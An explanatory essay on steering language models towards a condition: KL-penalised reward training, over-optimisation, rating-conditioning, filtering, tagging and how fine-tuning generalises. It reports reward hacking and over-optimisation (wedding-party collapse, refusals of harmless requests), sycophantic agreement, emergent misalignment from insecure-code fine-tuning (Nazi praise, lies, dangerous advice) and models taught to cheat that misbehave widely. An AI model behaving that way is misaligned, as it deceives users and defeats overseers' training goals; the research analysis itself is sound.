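A method that estimates the chance of meeting the condition during generation has to repeat that work for every text. Training does the work in advance and stores the result in the model's weights, so the trained model can generate text as usual. Training needs only a score for each finished text, so it also suits conditions like positive sentiment, for which no program can list the allowed tokens.

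### Where penalised training leads

In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring texts more probable. If reward were the only goal, the best possible model would always write the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward matched people's preferences perfectly.

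Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model p. If r(x) is the reward for the text x, they look for the model q that maximises

(average of r(x) over texts drawn from q) − β · KL(q‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define the distribution

t(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / N,

where N makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(t(x)/p(x)) + β log N. When this expression replaces r(x) in the objective, the terms containing p cancel, leaving

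β log N − β · KL(q‖t).

Only the second term depends on q, and it reaches its maximum of zero when q equals t. The optimal q is therefore the old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already known in research on control.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favour of the text x, and t is the updated belief. On this view, training and rejection sampling are two ways of approximating the target t, which can be chosen separately from the method. A bad result may then mean that the target was wrong or that the method did not reach it.

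They question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. Models degenerate without the penalty, and the method of Khalifa and colleagues works about as well by moving a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward. They also concede that the Bayesian view doesn't explain everything, including other researchers' finding that the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

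### Tilting is not conditioning

Suppose half of a model's texts are positive, and positive texts earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the probability of positive texts by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling, so they make up 88 percent of the output. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share is 99.995 percent. The share never reaches 100 percent because a finite reward makes the other texts rarer without removing them.

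The same reward achieves much less when the condition is rare:

| Share of acceptable texts before training | Share at the optimum, β = 0.5 | Share at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.73% | 95.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 2.2% |

A yes-or-no reward multiplies the probability of every acceptable text by the same factor, so these texts keep their original proportions. Discarding the unacceptable texts that the model still produces would give the exact conditional distribution. The optimum also approaches that distribution as β shrinks towards zero. When β is exactly zero, an optimal model need not match the distribution, because a model that always writes the same positive text gets as much reward as one that writes all of them.

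A condition that must never fail corresponds to a reward of minus infinity for every failing text. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but should otherwise behave normally, and their target for it is the exact conditional distribution. (The paper accidentally swaps the 1 and the 0 in the definition of the condition.)

Graded rewards do change the proportions. Under the graded condition described earlier, the probability of a text that nine in ten readers rate as positive should rise by a factor of three relative to that of a text that three in ten rate as positive. If a developer uses the share of readers as the reward, the factor is exp(0.6/β), which is 3.3 for β = 0.5 but 403 for β = 0.1. To get exactly three, the developer has to set the reward to β times the logarithm of the share.

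All of this describes the optimum, which a training run may not reach. The objective also penalizes lost variety only lightly. Suppose a model writes only half of the texts in the target distribution, measured by probability, but in the right proportions. Its KL divergence from the target is log 2, or 0.69 nats. With β = 0.1, this lowers the objective by only 0.07 units of reward, so there is little pressure to recover the missing half. Kim and colleagues got their best results with a method that measures the divergence in the other direction, which makes it infinite if the model omits any of the target texts.

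### Which conditions training can reach

Jermyn showed that reward training can imitate any prompt. His reward gives a text λ points for each token that matches the prompt's token in the same position, so the maximum for "Mary had a little" is 4λ. As λ grows, the probability of texts with even one wrong token becomes negligible, and the optimum approaches the distribution the prompt would produce. In the miniature language with 27 equally probable texts, rewarding an "a" in the first position with λ = 5β makes 98.7 percent of the texts start with "a".

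The reward can depend on the whole text rather than on fixed positions, such as whether it contains a c or how positive readers find it. In principle, training can therefore impose every condition that a prompt can, as well as all three of Jermyn's examples.

Jermyn named two limits of this kind of training. First, it cannot add texts that the model never produces, because zero times any factor is still zero. Real models give every text some probability, so this limit rarely applies literally. Second, rare successes cause nearly the same problem, because training uses texts sampled from the model and, like rejection sampling, needs a huge number of samples when few succeed. Jermyn's example was again factoring a large number. He concluded that training suits properties that are easy to recognise and not too rare under the original model, or under that model with a helpful prompt. Kim and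 colleagues used this last idea by taking their first training examples from a prompted model.

Training also doesn't remove the need to look ahead. At the optimum, the probability of the next token v after a partial text s is

p(v | s) · H(sv) / H(s),

where H(s) is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the original model's completions of s. This is the earlier rule with H in place of the continuation probability. The trained network has to produce these ratios from its weights alone, and the hardness theorems show that for some conditions no fast network can. For sentiment, a good approximation seems much more likely, since a reader can often guess from the opening whether a story will be cheerful.

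### GPT-2 and the smiling constables

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a "positive and happy" way. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of four continuations people would choose as the most positive. The reward model gives each continuation a score, and the predicted chance that people choose it is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations with higher scores, with a KL penalty.

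People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 human choices to those of the original model 88 percent of the time. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference. People also preferred the model trained on human choices 77 percent of the time to one whose reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so the classifier was a poor substitute for readers of fiction. The evaluators came from the same company as the people who made the training choices, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the results show only that the model learned what those people picked.

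The researchers adjusted β during training so that the sentiment model ended up 10 nats from the original. Conditioning exactly on a property that half of all texts have moves a model only 0.69 nats, while a distance of 10 nats corresponds to a property that one text in 22,000 has. The trained model could therefore become much more positive, or much less varied, than the word "positive" requires.

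The published samples suggest that it did both. In one passage, three characters walk up to a police constable to report people who have terrified a village. The original model's three continuations open with an introduction, a request to speak to an officer and an offer of help. In all three of the trained model's continuations, the policeman smiles.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked how close training comes to the theoretical optimum, using a smaller model and the review classifier as the reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many texts from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r(x)/β). After two million continuations, the trained model received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. They compared only the average reward, so the trained model may still have produced texts in the wrong proportions.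 The comparison also covered only fairly small divergences, because at larger ones the texts with the most weight are too rare to sample from the original model.

When the researchers removed the penalty, the model wrote strings of repeated words and exclamation marks that were nearly the same for different passages. In a different failure, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told people never to choose sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. They were asleep and discovered the problem only after training finished.

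### Wedding parties

The earliest public account of a well-known anecdote about another OpenAI sentiment model appears to be in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. According to the post, a team that included Paul Christiano, who also worked on the 2019 study, accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

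The account is second-hand and includes no measurements. Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so the model must be older than that. It may have been related to the 2019 model, but nothing in the account confirms this.

One reader of the post suggested that the reward model was weak and much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The formula for the optimum shows how large an effect such a small bias could have. Suppose that one in a thousand of the model's happy texts is about a wedding, and that a classifier gives wedding scenes a 99 percent probability of being positive and other happy scenes 90 percent. If the reward is the classifier's log odds, as in the experiment with Amazon reviews, wedding scenes get 2.4 points more.

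| Penalty strength β | Weddings among happy texts at the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 99.4% |

Training can therefore reach its optimum and still produce almost only texts about weddings. If training instead uses a pass mark, so that every text the classifier rates at 90 percent or higher earns the same reward, weddings stay at 0.1 percent of the happy texts for any β above zero.

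Researchers call this failure over-optimisation, because the score keeps rising after the texts have stopped improving. To detect it, they can train two reward models on separate human choices, use one for training and score the results with both. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* plots the two scores against the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If only the score used in training keeps rising, the language model is exploiting errors in that reward model. The lecture also lists signs of over-optimisation in early chatbots, including stock phrases, constant apologies and refusals of harmless requests. RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says it is an open question which errors in the training process cause these failures. For instance, the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, or it may have fitted its examples too closely.

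A test that looks at one token at a time could miss a collapse like the one into wedding parties. A reader made this point in a comment on *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a post whose title disputes that training on human feedback is especially to blame for repetitive models. The reader compared the wedding model to a grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent. The grandmaster may have many good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory. Similarly, a model could choose among many words at each step and still bring every story to a wedding.

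### Conditioning on a good rating or maximising it

Some AI safety researchers responded to such failures by proposing that developers condition on a high rating instead of maximising the rating. A developer would write each text's rating in front of it, train a model to predict the labelled texts, and then give the model a high rating and have it generate the text that comes next.

One argument for this approach is that it limits how much more likely a bad text can become. Conditioning on a top rating that a tenth of all texts receive multiplies the probability of any text by at most ten. If a scorer wrongly gives a manipulative text the top rating, that text becomes at most ten times as common. Maximising the rating without a penalty has no such limit and may produce a model that writes only the manipulative text.

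But a KL penalty also limits how far reward training can shift the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of any text by at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. By this measure, conditioning on a rating that one text in 22,000 receives is no safer than reward training with β = 0.1. Conditioning can also produce the same texts as reward training. In the wedding example, asking for a rating of at least 90 percent leaves weddings rare, while asking for at least 99 percent produces only weddings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a strong penalty makes the Bayesian update modest, while under a weak one the reward counts almost as absolute truth.

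Supporters of conditioning also argue that training a model only to predict labelled text does not reward it for pursuing a goal of its own, because any bias makes its predictions less accurate and training corrects it. They contrast this with reward training, which preserves a bias that raises the score. Critics reply that in both cases people know what the training rewarded but not what the network does internally. They add that if raters prefer texts that seem to come from a capable, purposeful author, a model conditioned on high ratings will imitate such authors too.

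There is little evidence about which training methods make a model's answers less varied. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, gave almost the same answer every time. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it often chose 97. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI had not trained the model that way. The model had apparently learned by imitating highly rated answers. If so, this kind of imitation can also greatly reduce variety.

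The penalty also seems to protect quality less in practice than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes findings that training with an explicit KL penalty raises the trained reward more at a given distance from the original model, but does not further improve the quality the reward is meant to measure. Stopping training early did about as well. A penalty limits how far a model can exploit a flawed scorer, but it does not identify which high scores are mistakes.

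### Adding a direction to the activations

Developers can also influence sentiment without changing the weights. A network represents the text so far as lists of numbers called activations. Averaging the activations for many positive texts and subtracting the average for negative ones gives a direction that roughly represents positive sentiment. A program can then add a multiple of this direction to the activations at every step of generation.

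Adding the direction just before the network computes its token scores has an effect that is easy to calculate. The score of each token v rises by a fixed amount a(v), which multiplies its probability by exp(a(v)) before rescaling. The formula resembles the one for reward training, except that the factor depends only on the token and not on the text likely to follow it. Words like "wonderful" therefore become more common even in "It would have been wonderful if he had lived". Adding the direction in an earlier layer lets later layers adapt its effect to the context. In either case, the method pushes a text towards positive sentiment with little compute, but nothing makes the result match the continuation probability.

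### Filtering and labelling the training texts

A developer who controls the original training can impose the condition most simply by filtering the training data. If the filter removes every negative text, the remaining texts are a sample from the data's exact conditional distribution, and a model that learned them perfectly would reproduce that distribution. This amounts to doing rejection sampling once, on the training texts.

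Filtering is common but usually crude. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual content and personal information from a recent model's training data. The model's developers plan to add filters for individual harms later. Broader rules can also remove useful data, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that lists of blocked sites and keywords may discard a large amount of it.

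A model trained on filtered data also learns nothing from the removed texts. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the undesirable texts and labelled them. They trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. For one group of models, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of the sentence. To generate text, they started the model with a "good" tag.

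The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. The tagged model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Of the five methods Korbak and colleagues compared, tagging offered the best overall balance between avoiding bad text and keeping the model's abilities. Filtering also did well at avoiding bad text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the models' abilities more than any other method.

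Tagging from the start also worked better than adding tags later. In a task that required models not to reveal personal information, where lower scores are better, models scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the last half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. The results of the later study on the timing of safety measures partly agree. In that study, models benefited in ordinary use when developers introduced the measures at the beginning of training or a fifth of the way through.

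These results come from models with only 124 million weights, and the classifier that labelled the training data also scored the output. The tagged models wrote somewhat less varied text, although none of them collapsed. When another language model searched for prompts that provoked toxic replies, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds. None of the three tasks involved sentiment, but toxicity is similar because a classifier has to judge it and no list of allowed tokens captures it.

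Tags work where an ordinary heading fails because they cover every text. The heading "No violence" in the earlier example gave the model the wrong proportions because it was missing from most peaceful stories, especially those about battles. Suppose instead that a tag at the start of every training text says whether readers would rate it as positive. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the tagged texts perfectly gives a text x after the "positive" tag the probability

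p(x) · P(positive | x) / P(positive),

where p is the distribution of the training texts without their tags. This is the exact conditional distribution for a graded condition. The program that adds the tag can read the whole text first, but the model sees the tag before it writes anything. A condition on the whole text has become a condition on the first token.

Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence separately worked substantially better than using one tag per document, but a "good" tag at the start then describes only the first sentence. The condition for the whole text is that no "bad" tag appears, which has the same form as "contains no c" and cannot be written as fixed tokens. Blocking the "bad" tag would make each new sentence start with a "good" tag, but it would distort the proportions as other masks do.

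*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a tag that serves only as a warning at random places in unsafe training texts, at a rate of 5 percent of the text's length, and never in safe ones. The probability the model assigns to the tag as the next token then indicates how unsafe the text is becoming, much as a separate classifier would. A search procedure compares several drafts and avoids those in which the tag is likely. The search is needed because the condition is again that a token never appears.

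Whether Jermyn's claim that fixed tokens cannot express positive sentiment is true therefore depends on the model. It holds for a model trained on ordinary text, but not for a successor trained on texts that start with a sentiment tag. The tag reflects the judgement of whoever or whatever assigned the labels, which may differ from readers' judgement. It also covers only sentiment, so a developer who later wants stories without violence has to label the data for violence and train again.

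## What a trained condition means on new inputs

A sentiment reward rates only the texts a model writes during training, and people then use the model for other things. Jermyn warned that nobody knows how the training will carry over to those uses, and he suggested two explanations a model could learn for a reward for positive text. People might be kinder than its earlier training data implied, or the law might restrict what people may record. A model that learned the first explanation should write more about people helping one another. With the second, it might write less about that, because a society that bans gloomy writing probably has little trust between strangers.

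### Same reviews, different wallets

Penalised reward training computes both the average reward and the KL penalty from texts the model writes for the training prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used passages from novels as prompts, so their objective did not depend on how the model would continue a letter or a news report. Two models that continue those passages identically get the same score, however much they differ on other prompts.

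Suppose a model has learned about three kinds of society:

| Society | Share of the training data | Film reviews that are positive | Lost wallets that the finder returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| Censored | 4% | 90% | 30% |
| Kind | 1% | 90% | 90% |

Initially, 59 percent of the model's stories about lost wallets end with the finder returning the wallet. After one positive review, an ideal predictor still assigns 91 percent probability to the ordinary society, because half of that society's reviews are positive. The share of stories that end with the wallet returned falls only from 59 to 58 percent.

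Twenty positive reviews in a row from the same society, however, lower the probability of the ordinary society to about 0.015 percent. The reviews are equally likely in the kind and censored societies, so the censored society remains four times as probable as the kind one, and the share of returned wallets drops to 42 percent. If the kind society had made up 4 percent of the training data and the censored one 1 percent, the same twenty reviews would have raised the share to 78 percent.

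The formula for the optimum of reward training scores each text separately, so it corresponds to the calculation with one review. If training covered every possible text and reached this optimum, it would determine the model's behaviour on every input. But real training uses a limited number of texts, often of one kind, to adjust weights that the model uses for all texts. The reward does not determine whether the adjusted model treats a cheerful review as a lucky draw, a sign of kindness or the work of a censor.

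### Training data as evidence about the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* explains in general terms why a model might infer such explanations. It compares a language model's training data to pictures from a camera, because the text that reaches the model depends on events in the world, what people write about them, and how developers collect and filter the results. Just as the ideal predictor in the coin experiments infers which coin it is seeing, a good predictor of text would infer these hidden circumstances from whatever a prompt or fine-tuning fixes, and write what follows from them.

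One example is the observation that Evan Hubinger, a co-author, is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, but one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake. The continuations would then be quite different, so to predict a condition's effect, a developer would need to know what the model has already learned.

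On this account, developers can condition only on observations and never directly on the facts behind them. Positive text, for example, is an observation that could result from kindness, which would change the world being recorded, or from censorship, which would change how the world is recorded.

However, a fine-tuned model may not behave like a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that pursues a stand-in goal such as writing grammatical sentences. The paper also leaves open whether prediction is the best description of models trained on human feedback. For example, over-optimisation is a simpler explanation for the OpenAI model's wedding parties than a prediction that the world is full of weddings.

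A simpler account of side effects is that training changed weights that many inputs share, so the new behaviour spread more widely than intended, to inputs that resemble the training ones. If so, the side effects should weaken as inputs become less similar to the training data. If the model instead inferred an explanation for the training texts, the side effects should include whatever follows from that explanation, even on inputs that look nothing like those texts. Supplying a different explanation for the same texts should then change the side effects.

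### Flawed code and harmful advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such answers made up 20 percent of the total on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

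Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same flawed code, but the requests asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The second control supports the idea that the model inferred an explanation for the flaws, because only the apparent reason for the answers differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teaching purpose explains the flaws without malice.

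Another, duller explanation is that the control model may have learned to misbehave only when a request looks like a teacher's, which the test questions did not. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and then wrapped the test questions in a note about preparing class materials. The rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1 percent, while the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero. If a legitimate purpose made the requests innocent in training, it should do the same in a test, so the increase favours this explanation. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3 percent.

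Resemblance to the training data also matters for the original model. Its rate rose from 20 to 65 percent when the test questions contained cues from programming, as expected from simple spreading. But the answers were still about topics other than code, so the model had not just learned to repeat one mistake.

### Instructions that change what the same answers teach

In inoculation prompting, researchers leave the training answers unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* with GPT-4.1 and maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without the instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still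 in capitals.

Tan and colleagues then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment and put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. The broad misbehaviour became much rarer in all three, although the models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. The researchers suggest that the instruction explains away the malice a model would otherwise infer from the data.

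Their controls show that the instruction's meaning matters. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. In another experiment, they first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a speaker called Alice answers in German and one called Bob in Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the line "You are Alice". The model answered in German only as Alice and still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the model trained under the same line answered in German as Bob too. The earlier training about Alice had changed what the model learned from the German answers, as the inference account predicts.

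One of the three datasets contained only harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on it still gave misaligned answers to other questions, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model perceives ill intent even in harmless answers. But a model that had only learned to prefer what most people dislike might also praise a dictator, so the result also fits the explanation that the trained preference simply spread to other questions.

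One test fits the inference account less well. Some training data can make a model fonder of owls without mentioning them. An instruction about loving owls prevented this, but so did one about hating owls, while one about loving birds had no effect. Hating owls does not explain a love of owls, so the effect seems to have come from the word "owl" itself.

### Trained tone

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, come closer to Jermyn's example. They trained a small base model, Qwen-2-7B, on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. As a baseline, they trained a model without an added instruction and told it to be respectful only when testing it. Four of five instructions to write mean or harassing replies produced less toxic models than the baseline. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked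 less well, as did a request for text that would trigger a moderation system, even though toxic replies do trigger such systems.

Another dataset, in which users' answers to maths problems were always correct, taught a model to praise users and confirm their answers. Most instructions to praise the user, when included during training, made the trained model praise people less but did not stop it agreeing with wrong answers. Only instructions that presented the user's answer as correct reduced that agreement, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced it much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

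Wichers and colleagues offer a theory that needs no inferred explanation:

change in the trait without the instruction = k · (level in the training answers − level the untrained model shows with the instruction).

The number k measures how fully the effect of training carries over once the instruction is removed. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for playfulness, and the untrained model scores 10 normally and 70 when asked to be playful. With k = 1, ordinary training adds 70 points. Training with the instruction adds only 10, because the instruction already raises the model's score to 70, so the trained model scores 20 without the instruction.

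Tests of the theory on GPT-4.1 mini covered eight traits, including optimism and empathy, and k was usually close to 1. The theory also explains why, when the training answers were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning empathy as well. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already supplied some of the empathy. These results support the simple explanation that a trained tone spreads to related ones, and the model's view of why the answers were cheerful plays no part in them.

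But k can also be close to zero. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 harmless answers about topics like a favourite composer match Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question had the same unusual formatting as the training examples. When each training example began with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models hardly ever did so in tests without that instruction. With the instruction restored at test time, the rate was nearly 100 percent. The untrained model presumably almost never calls itself Hitler with that instruction, so training had a large effect with the instruction and almost none without it.

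The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the Hitler persona back in many answers. If the model had learned to adopt the persona because it was instructed to, this instruction should have suppressed it. The behaviour seems to depend partly on the instruction's wording. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for wording very close to that prompt.

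The training data also affects this. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. With that instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of other questions after training on its own answers, and to 21.6 percent after training on another model's. When it had trained on its own answers, the opposite instruction had no effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind the training answers also helped. That reasoning often states why the answer is wrong on purpose, so this result somewhat supports the inference account.

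### Distance and ready-made characters

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for simple spreading in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was to the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest test prompts produced the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Rewriting content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

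The correlation is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, both of which make a correlation stronger. For three of the four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, so they left more room for a harmful answer. But the pattern also appeared with the insecure code, which did not have this problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

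However, this dependence on distance does not rule out inference. A model that inferred that a malicious adviser wrote its training answers would also apply that inference most strongly to requests for advice. Li and colleagues have a better argument against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character. When they prompted a model to play such a character, the harmfulness of its answers did not depend on distance.

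Other studies suggest that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already knows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a few directions in a model's activations that represent such characters before fine-tuning begins. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without any fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent. This is good evidence that the directions cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence of inference, because training might strengthen a villain's traits simply as an easy way to make the training answers more probable.

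In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. If the content alone led the model to infer a malicious author, both versions should have caused misalignment. The result agrees better with Li and colleagues' finding that format matters.

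Findings differ on whether different datasets cause the same internal change. The persona study found a shared core across four unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues found nearly the same direction for bad medical and financial advice, but an unrelated one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

### A test that could separate the accounts

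Nearly all of these studies trained models to imitate fixed answers. The main exception is work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. In that work, reinforcement learning taught models to cheat on tasks, and the models then misbehaved more widely. Inoculation reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent. Without inoculation, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A reward can therefore change behaviour on one kind of input and leave it largely unchanged on another.

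The explanations in these experiments also concern the speaker, who may be malicious, playful or called Alice. Jermyn's explanations concern the world, and none of the experiments tests those. A suitable test would look for inputs on which the possible effects of a reward for cheerful film reviews differ:

| New input | People are kinder | Gloomy text is restricted | The cheerful tone spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
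| A published news report | More cheerful | More cheerful | More cheerful |
| A secret diary | More cheerful | Little change | More cheerful |
| A story about a lost wallet | Finder returns it more often | Finder returns it less often | Finder returns it more often |

The experiment with Alice and Bob suggests a design in which researchers could first train one copy of a model on texts about a country where censors remove gloomy writing, and another on texts about a country where people have become kinder. Both copies would then get the same reward for writing cheerful film reviews from their respective countries. If both copies then wrote more cheerful published reports, but only the second wrote more cheerful secret diaries, the effect of the reward would have depended on the explanation for the cheerful reviews. If the reward changed the diaries equally in both copies, a simple spread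 of cheerfulness from reviews to other writing would be enough to explain the result.

Two controls would be necessary. Copies that get the first stage but no reward would show how much of the difference comes from the texts about the country. The diaries and news reports should also be equally close to the reviews by Li and colleagues' measure. Otherwise, distance alone could explain why one changed more than the other.

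### Filters and masks on new inputs

Filtering and masking leave the weights unchanged, so a condition on one task has no effect on another. A filter that keeps only positive film reviews does not alter the model's stories about lost wallets. Someone who wants cheerful stories has to filter the stories too.

The sentiment classifier is also a trained model, so it has the same problem with new inputs. If it learned from film reviews, it may misjudge diaries. A chess mask avoids this problem because the rules of chess are the same in every position.

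If a system adds each accepted review to the prompt for the next text, the prompt eventually contains twenty positive reviews in a row. In the example with three societies, an ideal predictor would then infer from them that censorship is likely. Starting every text from a fresh prompt prevents this. Fine-tuning the model on the accepted reviews changes its weights, so its behavior on new inputs is as uncertain as after any other training.
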